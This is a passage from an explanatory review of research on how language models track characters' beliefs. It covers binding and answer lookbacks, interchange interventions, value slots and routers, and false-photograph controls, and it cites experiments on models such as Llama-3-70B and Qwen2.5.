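- The pointer is another copy of the marker, at the point where the model needs the payload.

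Since the pointer and the address come from the same source, an attention head can match them as query q and key k. If r_t is the residual stream at the position that needs the information and r_s the residual stream at an earlier position, then

q = W_Q r_t,  k = W_K r_s,  v = W_V r_s

The head gives the earlier position a weight proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where d is the number of entries in each of the vectors q and k, and copies v from that position. In a lookback, the pointer determines q, the address determines k, and v carries the payload. The two copies of the marker need not be identical, as long as W_Q and W_K turn them into vectors that match.

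A library works in a similar way, with the same shelf mark in the catalogue and on the spine of the book. The arrangement makes sense for a model that processes a story before it reaches the question. It would be wasteful to work out every answer that someone might ask for, so the model can store information with labels and fetch it when needed. (Whether it works out any beliefs before a question arrives is the subject of a later section.)

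### Bob, Carla and two drinks

To study beliefs in this way, Prakash and colleagues wrote CausalToM, a set of short stories about two characters who each fill a container. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer is "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup but "unknown" for Bob's, because he did not fill the cup and nothing in the story suggests that he saw inside it. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and researchers can change any of these without changing the rest of the story.

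The main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model reaches the answer "coffee" as follows.

| Layers | Where in the text | What the activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | Markers for "second character" and "second object" |
| 33–38 | "coffee" in the story | Copies of both markers, together with one for "second state" |
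| 34–52 | The colon after "Answer" | The marker for "second state" |
| 52–56 | The colon after "Answer" | The word "coffee" arrives |

This involves two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the model gives the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question the same markers they had in the story and copies those markers to the final position. There they act as a pointer that matches the address stored at "coffee". The payload is only the marker for "second state". In the answer lookback, that marker acts as the pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

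Llama-3-70B appears to go to the same word twice, first for its number and then for its name, though a model could in principle fetch "coffee" in one step. The best evidence for two steps is an experiment in which the number and the name lead to different answers.

### The pointer swap

Prakash and colleagues wrote their account as a small program whose variables stand for the markers. For each test, they took an original story and a second one, the donor, and worked out what the program would answer if one of its variables took its value from the donor story. They then copied the corresponding activations in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two agree:

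IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = program's answer after the swap]

The term in brackets is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. Each experiment has n = 80 pairs of stories.

The pointer swap uses two stories, both followed by a question about Carla's cup. In the original story, Bob goes first with beer and Carla goes second with coffee. In the donor story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The researchers copy the activations at the final colon from the donor run into the original run. The model's answer then depends on what those activations hold.

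| If the copied activations hold | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Tea |
| The name and container in the question | Coffee |
| The marker for the right drink's place in the order | Beer |

The model consistently answered "beer" when the swap took place anywhere between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when it took place beyond layer 56.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. The donor run can't have supplied the word, since no one in the donor story has beer. Copying the question's content would have left the answer at "coffee", because Carla and the cup are the same in both. The result makes sense if the copied activations encode "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the donor and beer in the original. This result is much more informative than one where the model repeats the donor's answer, because that could happen whether the activations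 held a reference or the answer itself.

One weakness is that beer is also the only other drink in the original story, so any change that drove the model away from "coffee" might make it answer "beer". Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, avoided this by using lists of four facts, such as who eats what. Zhou measured how the activations at the end of the prompt change when the question asks about a different place in the list, averaged this change over several lists, and added it to the activations for a new list with different names and foods. This produced the one predicted answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions of the same length almost never worked. These experiments concern stated facts rather than beliefs, but they make it unlikely that the pointer swap works only because the story has two drinks.

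### Checking the earlier steps

The drink words come earlier in the process. To find out what information the model stores at them, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the donor story, where it came second, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same, but the answer to the question about Carla's cup changed from "coffee" to "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. After the swap, the activations at "beer" contain the markers for the second character and second object, which the model uses to answer this question.

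Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the model copies the markers at "Carla" and "cup" to both the drink word and the question, as the account claims. If it does, swapping the markers at the source should change both copies together, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. The swap had little effect on the answers, as predicted. The researchers then repeated it while holding the activations at the drink words fixed, so that only the copy in the question could change. This time, swaps in layers 20 to 34 switched the answer to the other drink. If "Carla" and "cup" mattered only in some general way, there would be no reason to expect the switch to depend on freezing the drink words.

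For several of these tests they also looked for a small set of directions that carries the marker, instead of replacing the whole activation. The new activation is

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

where h_o comes from the original run, h_c from the donor run, and W keeps only the chosen directions. This gave similar results, though it is less independent evidence. They chose the directions by training for the answer that the program predicted, so some success was to be expected, even though they used separate examples to check it. The swaps of whole activations involve no such training.

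### When one character can see another

A second version of CausalToM adds two sentences after the story that state who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to the question about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback, which adds what Carla did to what Bob knows.

One experiment used pairs of stories that differ in whether the character in the question can see the other character. Copying the activations at the visibility sentences from the story where the character can see into the one where they can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question and answer words had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set alone didn't work, but copying both together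 worked from layer 10 onwards.

The paper's explanation for the gap is that the model has split a visibility marker into an address at the visibility sentences and a pointer at the question. Copying only one of them between runs leaves a mismatch, so the lookback fails. This fits the data, but so might a simpler process in which the information moves gradually from the visibility sentences to the question over several layers, so that replacing either end halfway through would change only part of it. The visibility experiments have no equivalent of the pointer swap, which rules out more alternatives because the predicted answer belongs to neither run.

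The payload's contents are also unclear. Prakash and colleagues tried to identify them by stopping the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences and then restoring its access one layer at a time. The swap worked less well when they cut off the sentence about Carla's action, the first visibility sentence, or both. Some of the drop in early layers probably occurs because the model can't fetch the characters' markers. But with both sentences cut off, the swap still worked poorly after layer 15, when those markers should already be in place. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the payload is the observed character's marker, which the model could then use to find what that character did.

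In a story with two characters, a payload meaning "Bob knows everything" would give the same answers as one meaning "Bob knows what Carla did", because Bob has only Carla to watch. Adding a third character would distinguish the two. Prakash and colleagues wrote such stories, but none of the three models they tested could consistently answer the visibility questions, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain.

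### Ignorance and false belief

Prakash and colleagues designed CausalToM so that they could change one detail of a story and leave the rest intact. But someone fills each container only once, and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so the correct answer is always either what the container really holds or "unknown", with or without the visibility sentences. No character is mistaken in the way Noor and Maxi are. The stories test whether the model separates what a character knows from what the character does not know, which is only part of what a false-belief task requires.

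When the question is about a character's own container, the word "believe" makes little difference. Asking what Carla put in the cup would have the same answer, and a model could presumably find it with the same two lookbacks. In Zhou's lists of who eats what, the activations at the end of the prompt also encode a place in the list first and then the answer. The model probably uses lookbacks to retrieve facts in general, as Prakash and colleagues suggest when they call the pattern pervasive.

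Belief matters more when the question is about the other person's container. A question about Bob and the cup creates a pointer for "first character, second object", which matches neither of the stored addresses. The answer seems to depend on the match, because swapping only the markers for the two characters changed it from "unknown" to a drink. But the published program has no step for a failed match. In the network, each address would match half of the pointer, so something else must turn a partial match into "unknown", and the experiments don't show how this happens.

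The prompt also helps the model by stating that a character forms a belief only when they perform an action or can observe it, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The experiments therefore show how a model applies this rule, but not whether it would follow the rule without being told. They also leave out beliefs that the text states outright. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) reports that these beliefs need no lookback.

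The high success rates may not carry over to other kinds of text, because the stories come from just four templates. The number of samples is a smaller concern, since 80 successes out of 80 put the true rate for such stories above about 96%, with 95% confidence. The experiments use only stories the model answered correctly, but this doesn't matter much because Llama-3-70B got 95% of the basic questions and 92% of the visibility questions right.

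### Back to Noor's pitcher

Prakash and colleagues ran some of the experiments on BigToM, the source of Noor's story, to see whether the mechanism extends to false beliefs. In their example of the pointer swap, the correct answer for Noor's story is "almond milk". The donor is an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", is the state mentioned first. Copying the final activations from the donor into Noor's story made the model answer "oat milk", the state mentioned first in Noor's story. The swap had this effect between layers 33 and 51, almost the same range as in CausalToM. After layer 59, it made the model answer "thrilling plot".

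Activations from an unrelated story can change the answer from almond milk to oat milk. These activations can hardly contain anything about Noor, so the information they carry must be quite abstract. Activations were also swapped between stories where the character notices the change and stories where the character misses it. Copying the activations at the sentence about perception switched the answer to the other state when done in layers up to 17, and copying those at the question did so after layer 26. Copying both worked at all layers, as in CausalToM.

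These experiments involve false beliefs, so they fill part of the gap that CausalToM leaves. However, the two-fact rule from the probing studies could still explain the results, and ordering IDs are a plausible mechanism for it. The model could choose the state mentioned first if the character missed the change and the one mentioned second otherwise. A story that described the same events but mentioned almond milk before oat milk would test whether the pointer depends on the order of the words or the order of events.

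The role of the binding lookback is also less obvious in BigToM. In CausalToM, each drink goes with a different character and container, so a pair of markers is enough to identify it. In BigToM, both states belong to the same object. Sometimes no second character is involved, as when a projector loses power, so there is nobody to bind the new state to. Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all their binding experiments on BigToM, because changing one detail often makes the rest of the story incoherent. They describe the results as preliminary.

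They also found that the directions holding the pointer differ significantly between the two sets of stories, even though the pointer seems to mean the same thing in both. The model may have learned one general procedure that uses different directions in different contexts, or several similar procedures. This makes belief tracking harder to detect, since a detector built from the directions found in one kind of story might miss it in another.

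The mechanism seems to exist in more than one model. Repeating the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, with 80 samples each, gave the same overall pattern. These repeats used only swaps of whole activations because computing power was limited. Of the fifteen models tested, only the three studied scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences, so the account describes models that do the task well. Qwen2.5-14B also showed the binding and answer lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, as long as no character could see another.

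### Does numbering work in longer texts?

With two characters, one is always first and the other last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that these are the positions where order works best. They studied nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of words that belong together, and separated three ways of finding an answer. Suppose that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and that the question is about Tim. In the donor text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Copying the final activations from the donor to the original should give:

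- "jam" if they hold the place in the list, because Joe is second in the original;
- "ale" if they hold the name Ann, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism;
- "pie" if they hold a pointer straight to that word, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

In Gemma-2-2B, a group's place in the list almost completely determined the answer for the first and last of 20 groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports that place in the list has the same weakness there for this model.

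Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score of group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that the order marker picks out, and its width σ grows towards the middle of the list. The other terms add a fixed amount to i_L and i_R, the groups that the name and the direct pointer pick out. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used order alone, with no blurring, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely.

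The pointer swap result in CausalToM still holds. If Llama-3-70B had mainly used Carla's name to find the answer, copying the activations would not have changed its answer from "coffee". With two or three groups, the model does seem to rely mainly on order. But a novel may have twenty characters, most of them neither first nor last. To track what those characters believe, a model would probably have to rely more on their names, and might confuse characters who appear close together. Order is even less useful when the groups are far apart. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about order had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

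It is also unclear from CausalToM whether a model numbers characters or facts. The first character, container and drink all belong to the first fact, so both methods give the same result. Zhou separated them with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the activations were closer to the pattern for the second fact in at least 96% of cases in all three main models. These models apparently number facts rather than people, at least when each person appears in only one fact.

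A single number per fact would not easily explain how the model handles the question about Bob and the cup, which combines the character from one fact with the container from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a richer scheme in texts where each person has several attributes. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the activations at each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, so the cities formed a grid. Moving a city's activation across the grid changed which question the model answered with that city.

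A grid of this kind could also store beliefs, with one number for the character and another for the object. Each character would then have a separate entry for every object, which is necessary when two characters disagree about the same pitcher. CausalToM can't show whether Llama-3-70B stores beliefs this way, because no two characters in the dataset ever hold different beliefs about the same container.

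## Is a character's belief stored differently from facts, paintings and memories?

When a character is wrong about something, a model has to keep the character's belief separate from the fact. Paintings and past states require the same separation. A cup can be red in reality, blue according to Anna, green in a painting and white a year ago, and a reader has to keep all four colors apart. If a language model has special machinery for minds, we would expect it to treat Anna's belief differently from the painting.

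Two papers of July 2026 by the same three researchers test this. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* covers beliefs, while Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extend the experiments to paintings, dreams, the past and other contexts. The basic text in the belief experiments is two sentences long: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One of three unfinished sentences follows it:

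- "Anna thinks the cup is", where the right continuation is "blue".
- "In fact the cup is", where the right continuation is "red".
- "The cup is", which mentions no point of view. The models continued this with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases.

Anna never speaks, but the narrator states Anna's belief outright. The two sentences appear in random order, so a model that always repeats the last colour will be wrong half the time. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, tend to do this, so their prompts also include a few worked examples in different wording. With these examples, the three main models (Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) correctly answered at least 90% of the belief questions and 97% of the reality questions.

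### Distributed Alignment Search

Both papers rely on Distributed Alignment Search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for finding directions in a model's activations that control a chosen answer. Swapping whole activations between two runs copies everything at one position, including much that has nothing to do with the cup. The search looks for a small part of the activation that is enough to change the answer:

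1. Choose a layer, a word position and a number of directions, and start with random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Run the model on an original text and on a donor text with a different answer, and replace the original's activation along those directions with the donor's.
3. Measure how probable the donor's answer has become, and rotate the directions slightly to make it more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
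4. Repeat this with many pairs of texts, then test the directions on pairs kept out of the search.

Step 2 uses the same swap that Prakash and colleagues used in their search for a small set of directions carrying a marker. As in their tests, success on the question used in the search is weak evidence, and the effect of the same directions on a different question is more informative. The belief paper reports this as transfer, which is the effect on the new question as a share of the effect on the original one, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

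### The value slot

Steele and colleagues tested whether Anna's belief is stored separately by searching for directions that change the answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" and then applying them to "In fact the cup is". These directions changed the answer about reality almost as much as the answer about Anna's belief, with a transfer of 95% on Qwen2.5-14B and 89% on Mistral-7B. The paper gives the range as 89–95%, although OLMo-2-7B averaged 87% (89% from belief to reality and 85% the other way). Random directions reached about 3%. The result also held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B and for texts about materials instead of colours.

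They call this small set of directions a value slot because it holds an attributed value, such as "blue", without specifying whose view it is.

The finding is less surprising than it sounds, because we would expect a model to represent the word "blue" in much the same way in both sentences. Directions that turn blue into green in one sentence would then do so in the other. The paper also describes the swap as happening sometimes at the word that gives the value and sometimes at the moment of answering. If the swap happened at the moment of answering, the directions might only encode the colour the model is about to write, which would make the transfer trivial. The earliest of the five layers is evidence against this, since it is only a quarter of the way through the network and models usually retrieve their answers later (Llama-3-70B did so around layer 52 of 80). The result mainly suggests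 that the colours in Anna's beliefs don't have controlling directions of their own.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text states Anna's belief but not Noor's. The belief paper covers unstated beliefs with texts in which Anna paints the cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue", which it can infer only from what Carol saw.

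Directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and directions trained on inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, with 74% to 97% transfer on base models. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%, while transfer from inferred to stated beliefs was 89%. The two sets of eight directions overlap in only about three dimensions, so stated and inferred beliefs have partly shared representations.

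Inferred and stated beliefs also differ in how the value gets into the slot. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer switched to the other colour in about 99% of cases on two Qwen models and Mistral. When the text stated her belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed the Qwen models' answers and changed only 5% of Mistral's. The researchers propose that an inferred belief reaches the slot through a lookback, as Prakash and colleagues described, while a stated belief goes in directly. Their evidence for this step comes from changing the text and observing the answers, and they did not trace the lookback inside these models.

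BigToM has no stories in which a character's belief depends on more than one event, but another test comes close. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a text saying that a character believed an object was one colour and that someone then painted it another. If the character saw the painting, the model answered with the new colour 91% of the time. If not, it kept the first colour 84% of the time. When the character saw the painting but the text then restated the original belief, the model always returned to the first colour.

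A rule that only checks whether the character saw the change can't produce that last result. A rule that takes the latest thing the character saw or is said to believe can, and in stories this short it is hard to say how that would differ from tracking the belief. The test had only 80 items, and it measured only the model's answers because outsiders can't access GPT-4o mini's activations.

### The router

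If both colours share a format, something else must make the model answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last word of the question. They took activations from a separate text about a different object in a different colour, such as one where Anna believes a hat is green. They then copied a few directions from those activations into "The cup is", which the model would normally continue with "red".

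The answer would become "green", the donor's colour, if the copied directions carried a colour, and "blue", the cup's own believed colour, if they carried something like "give the believed value". The model answered with the cup's own believed colour in 100% of cases. Copying from a text about reality instead changed answers about Anna's belief to the cup's real colour, also in 100% of cases. These results held on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 90 test items each.

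A router is a set of directions of this kind that selects whether the model reads out the character's value or the true one. As in the pointer swap in CausalToM, the donor text can't have supplied the answer, but "blue" is also the only other colour in the text about the cup. Comparing the two routers is the best protection against this weakness. Using the reality router in place of the belief router, or the reverse, had at most 20% of the correct router's effect in the main results and at most 28% in additional Qwen runs. The researchers had set a limit of 30% before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2. The two routers' directions are also nearly unrelated.

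The routers work with other wordings too. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

Swapping activations might still work through directions that the model never uses by itself. To check, the researchers ran the models on ordinary texts and removed the part of the activation along the router, without copying anything in its place.

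| Model | Question about | Correct before | Correct after removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing random directions or the other question's router changed OLMo-2's scores by less than one percentage point. The scores in the last column are far below what guessing between two colours would give, because the model switches to the other colour. Damage to its general ability to read the text would be unlikely to cause such a consistent switch.

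The reality scores suggest that the model also needs a router to retrieve the true value, rather than returning it by default. The plain question "The cup is" presumably activates the reality router without a further cue.

### Is there a label at the colour word as well?

On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the colour word classified whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence with 100% accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28. This complicates the claim in the paper's title, which places the separation between belief and reality in the routing, because the distinction is also present where the model holds the value, though outside the slot.

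This isn't very surprising, since "blue" comes shortly after "believes" and the model combines each word with its context. But the router may depend on it. To give "blue" as Anna's colour, the model has to find which colour goes with the belief, and a label at the colour word would make that possible, much as an address does in a lookback. The experiments show that the value and the label occupy different directions, but not that the model stores the value without a label.

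They also don't test how the model chooses between characters. Only Anna has a belief about the cup, so a router that selects "what someone believes" would give the same results as one that selects "what Anna believes". A text in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is really red would distinguish the two. The closest result in the paper is a preliminary one on beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. These used the same value slot as ordinary beliefs in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but a separate router in another, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B.

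### Mental spaces

Scholars of language disagree about whether beliefs belong in the same category as paintings, the past and hypotheticals. Formal semantics, which uses logic to describe meaning, distinguishes them because they permit different inferences. Suppose the cup is Ben's birthday present. If the cup was blue yesterday, Ben's present was blue yesterday. But Anna can believe that the cup is blue without believing that Ben's present is blue, if she doesn't know that the cup is his present.

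The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead described all of these contexts as products of one operation. In his theory, phrases such as "Anna believes", "in the painting" and "yesterday" each open a mental space, a partial scene where familiar objects can have different properties.

Steele and colleagues tested three language models of about three billion parameters each to see which arrangement they resemble. In a typical text, the cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the last sentence is "Consider the cup." Nine kinds of phrase could introduce the second colour, including a belief, a dream, a film, the past and a hypothetical. The texts about the past only state how things were, so they don't cover a character's memories. Probes at the final "cup" in Qwen2.5-3B decoded the real colour with 96% accuracy and the colour in the painting with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

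They then trained eight directions to control the answer for one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied them unchanged to the others. The transfer index compares the results with two reference points:

T = (c − r) / (w − r)

Here c is how often the trained directions change the answer in a new kind of context, w is how often they change it in the kind they were trained on, and r is how often random directions change it. An index of 0 means the trained directions are no better than random ones, and 1 means they work as well in the new context as in the old one. For example, if c is 0.83, w is 1 and r is 0.37, then T = 0.46 / 0.63, or about 0.73.

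| Model | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | about 92% | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but the lowest runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fall slightly short, so the sharing is substantial but incomplete. Directions trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, which were not used in training, in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with about 30% for random directions.

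In all three models, directions trained on paintings transferred less well than directions trained on other contexts. Beliefs showed no such gap. Directions transferred between beliefs and statements about what is possible or hypothetical slightly better than they usually did between different classes of context. If these models treat any context separately, it is paintings rather than beliefs. However, none of the texts involves an inference like the one about Ben's present, so the models might still treat beliefs differently when such an inference is needed.

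Inferring a value also seems to produce similar internal representations in different contexts. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions trained on beliefs inferred from what a character saw were 99.6% as effective on the colour of a painting inferred from the painting's source. The directions for stated values were less specific. This result again comes from one model, but it suggests that even the step from seeing to believing shares mechanisms with a task that has no observer.

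Much of the transfer has a simpler explanation. These texts contain only two colours, the real one and one other, so a switch meaning "give the colour that isn't real" would carry over from hypotheticals to beliefs and paintings without distinguishing between them. Some results suggest that models can be more selective. For example, in texts about what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the router for past beliefs had no effect on present ones, and vice versa.

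That evidence also has a weakness, because the search trained those routers to separate the two cases and may have isolated only the difference between "used to believe" and "believes". It is still unknown whether the routers for a belief can be told apart from those for a painting when one text contains both.

### Stating a value and applying a rule to it

So far the models have only had to name a colour. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave them the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. The models then had to name either an object's colour or its recipient. The table shows how often the trained directions changed each answer.

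| Directions trained to change | Qwen2.5-3B: colour | Qwen2.5-3B: recipient | Falcon3-3B: colour | Falcon3-3B: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

After an edit to the colour directions, Qwen could call a blue object red and still send it to Anna, as the rule required for blue objects. This separation between the stated colour and the recipient is much weaker in Falcon3, where changing the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. One possible explanation for the separation is that the model sorts the colours into two groups and then uses only the group to choose the recipient. The recipient directions would then encode "blue or green" rather than a second copy of the colour.

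No character in this experiment held a belief, since Anna and Ben appear only as recipients. The experiment therefore can't show that a model uses different directions to state what Noor believes and to predict what Noor will do. Different directions would fit the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose steering direction improved answers about beliefs far more than answers about actions. If the directions do differ, correcting what a model writes about a character's belief might not change its predictions of what that character will do.

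### Does the search find the model's own mechanism?

Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) raised a general objection to this kind of research. If researchers may use any function to match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, they can match any network to any algorithm, so a successful match doesn't show that the network uses that algorithm.

Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear directions, subtract the effect of random directions, and rely on patterns that the search did not optimise for, such as transfer from belief to reality. Removing OLMo-2's router is probably their strongest answer, because the model was reading an ordinary text and nothing came from a donor.

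Random directions are a fairly easy standard to beat because they are untrained. A harder test would be to train directions on an arbitrary distinction and check whether they transfer as well. The random baseline is also sometimes high. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, copying a single random direction changed 58% of answers, compared with 88% for one trained direction and 100% for four, so some of the effect comes from the copying itself.

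One of the researchers' checks also failed. Copying the belief router into a question that is already about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers on the Qwen models. The researchers attribute this to activations that differ slightly from those the model would normally produce.

The texts also come from only a few templates, mostly with four colours and everyday objects. Most of the models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B met the accuracy requirements for both the belief and reality questions on only one of five text samples, although Qwen2.5-14B met them on all five. The findings seem fairly secure for short statements of this kind, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for ordinary stories.

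### The false-photograph control

Paintings are an imperfect comparison for false beliefs, because a painting of a green cup isn't wrong or out of date. The false-photograph task from psychology, which Zaitchik described in 1990, is a closer comparison. In a version based on Noor's story, someone photographs the contents of the pitcher before the swap, and the question is which milk the photograph shows. The reasoning is much the same as for Noor's belief, because both require keeping track of what was in the pitcher before the swap, but the photograph question doesn't involve anyone's mind.

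In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used stories about false photographs as a control when looking for brain regions involved in thinking about minds. The network that researchers find by comparing false-belief stories with these controls includes the temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain. If language models have something similar, some of their units should respond more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and removing those units should mainly harm reasoning about minds.

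AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, tried this on ten models. Using ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, they removed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the belief stories relative to the photograph stories. Only four models then did worse on the ToMi stories in the way one would expect if the units were specialised. The same approach worked far better for language, where comparing sentences with meaningless strings identified important units in all ten models tested.

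A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the selected units, however, did no more damage to performance than removing random units or the least responsive ones. Removing units selected with arithmetic problems hurt performance on the false-belief tests more than removing units selected with false-belief stories.

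In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place similar units close together and found units that responded more strongly to beliefs than to photographs. The effect was weak, with a d′ (the difference between two average responses relative to how much the responses vary) of 0.15. The d′ was 0.54 for hard arithmetic over easier questions and 1.39 for sentences over meaningless strings.

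Ten stories is a small sample for choosing among more than a hundred thousand units, so poor selection might explain these weak results. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition. In one story, Tom leaves keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a matching photograph-type story, a printed bus timetable is out of date.

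Across 20 models and several such contrasts, removing the selected units reduced performance on questions about minds slightly more than removing the least responsive units did. The estimated drop was 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than the drop from removing the least responsive units. The contrasts also included desires, moral judgements and economic games, so this small effect isn't specific to false beliefs. Removing the selected units had a similar effect on entity tracking, which means following which object is where. A system for keeping track of changing situations would explain this at least as well as a system for reasoning about minds.

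Some evidence points the other way. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Social reasoning tasks shared far more of these neurons with one another than with tasks about language, mathematics or physical objects. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered performance by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks of other types.

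These models are larger than most of those in the photograph studies, which may matter. But only one of the social tasks is about beliefs. The others are mostly about emotions, goals, relationships and norms, and none of the 46 tasks is a false-photograph task. The results show that models partly separate social reasoning from other reasoning, but models could still use the same mechanisms for a mistaken person and an outdated photograph.

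*Mechanist* (2026) also reports attention heads that matter for separating world knowledge, personal belief and attributed belief. In Pythia-1B, these heads develop during training alongside the abilities they support, and similar heads exist in OLMo. Showing that the heads are specific to minds would require replacing the believer with a photograph and finding that the heads no longer matter.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) reports this kind of substitution in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin varied the initial belief, the state of the world and the correct answer separately, and found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a character's belief or a photograph. Another group in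 later layers retrieved the answer.

This experiment gives more direct evidence than the earlier searches for specialised units because it compares a belief and a photograph in the same causal test. The result comes from an undergraduate thesis on one model, so it needs to be replicated on others. But it fits the results on paintings and hypotheticals, and heads that perform the same function for a photograph seem unlikely to depend on adopting anyone's point of view.

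## Is a character's belief kept active when nobody asks about it?

The experiments on value slots and routers all end with a question or an unfinished sentence about a belief or an object. They show how a model retrieves Anna's belief at that point, but not what it does with the belief before then. The model might keep a character's belief active throughout a story, so that Noor's mistake could affect how it processes any later sentence. Or it might work out Noor's belief only when a question requires it.

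There are at least three ways this could work:

- The model carries the belief along, so that the activations at each later word include it, whatever that word is about.
- The model works out the belief on reading that Noor missed the swap and leaves it at those words, where later words can fetch it.
- The model stores only the ingredients, such as the two kinds of milk and whether Noor was looking, and combines them when the text requires it.

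### What the existing methods can show

Zhu and colleagues' probes can't show whether a model keeps Noor's belief active before anything asks about it. Each label records whether an added statement is true according to Noor, so there is nothing to label until that statement appears. Testing for the belief earlier would require a different probe, trained to read which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher.

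Interchange interventions are more informative here. Because activations can't depend on later text, the markers that Prakash and colleagues found at "coffee" were in place before the model read the question about Carla's cup. Carla filled the cup, so a stored link between her, the cup and the coffee is arguably already a record of what she believes.

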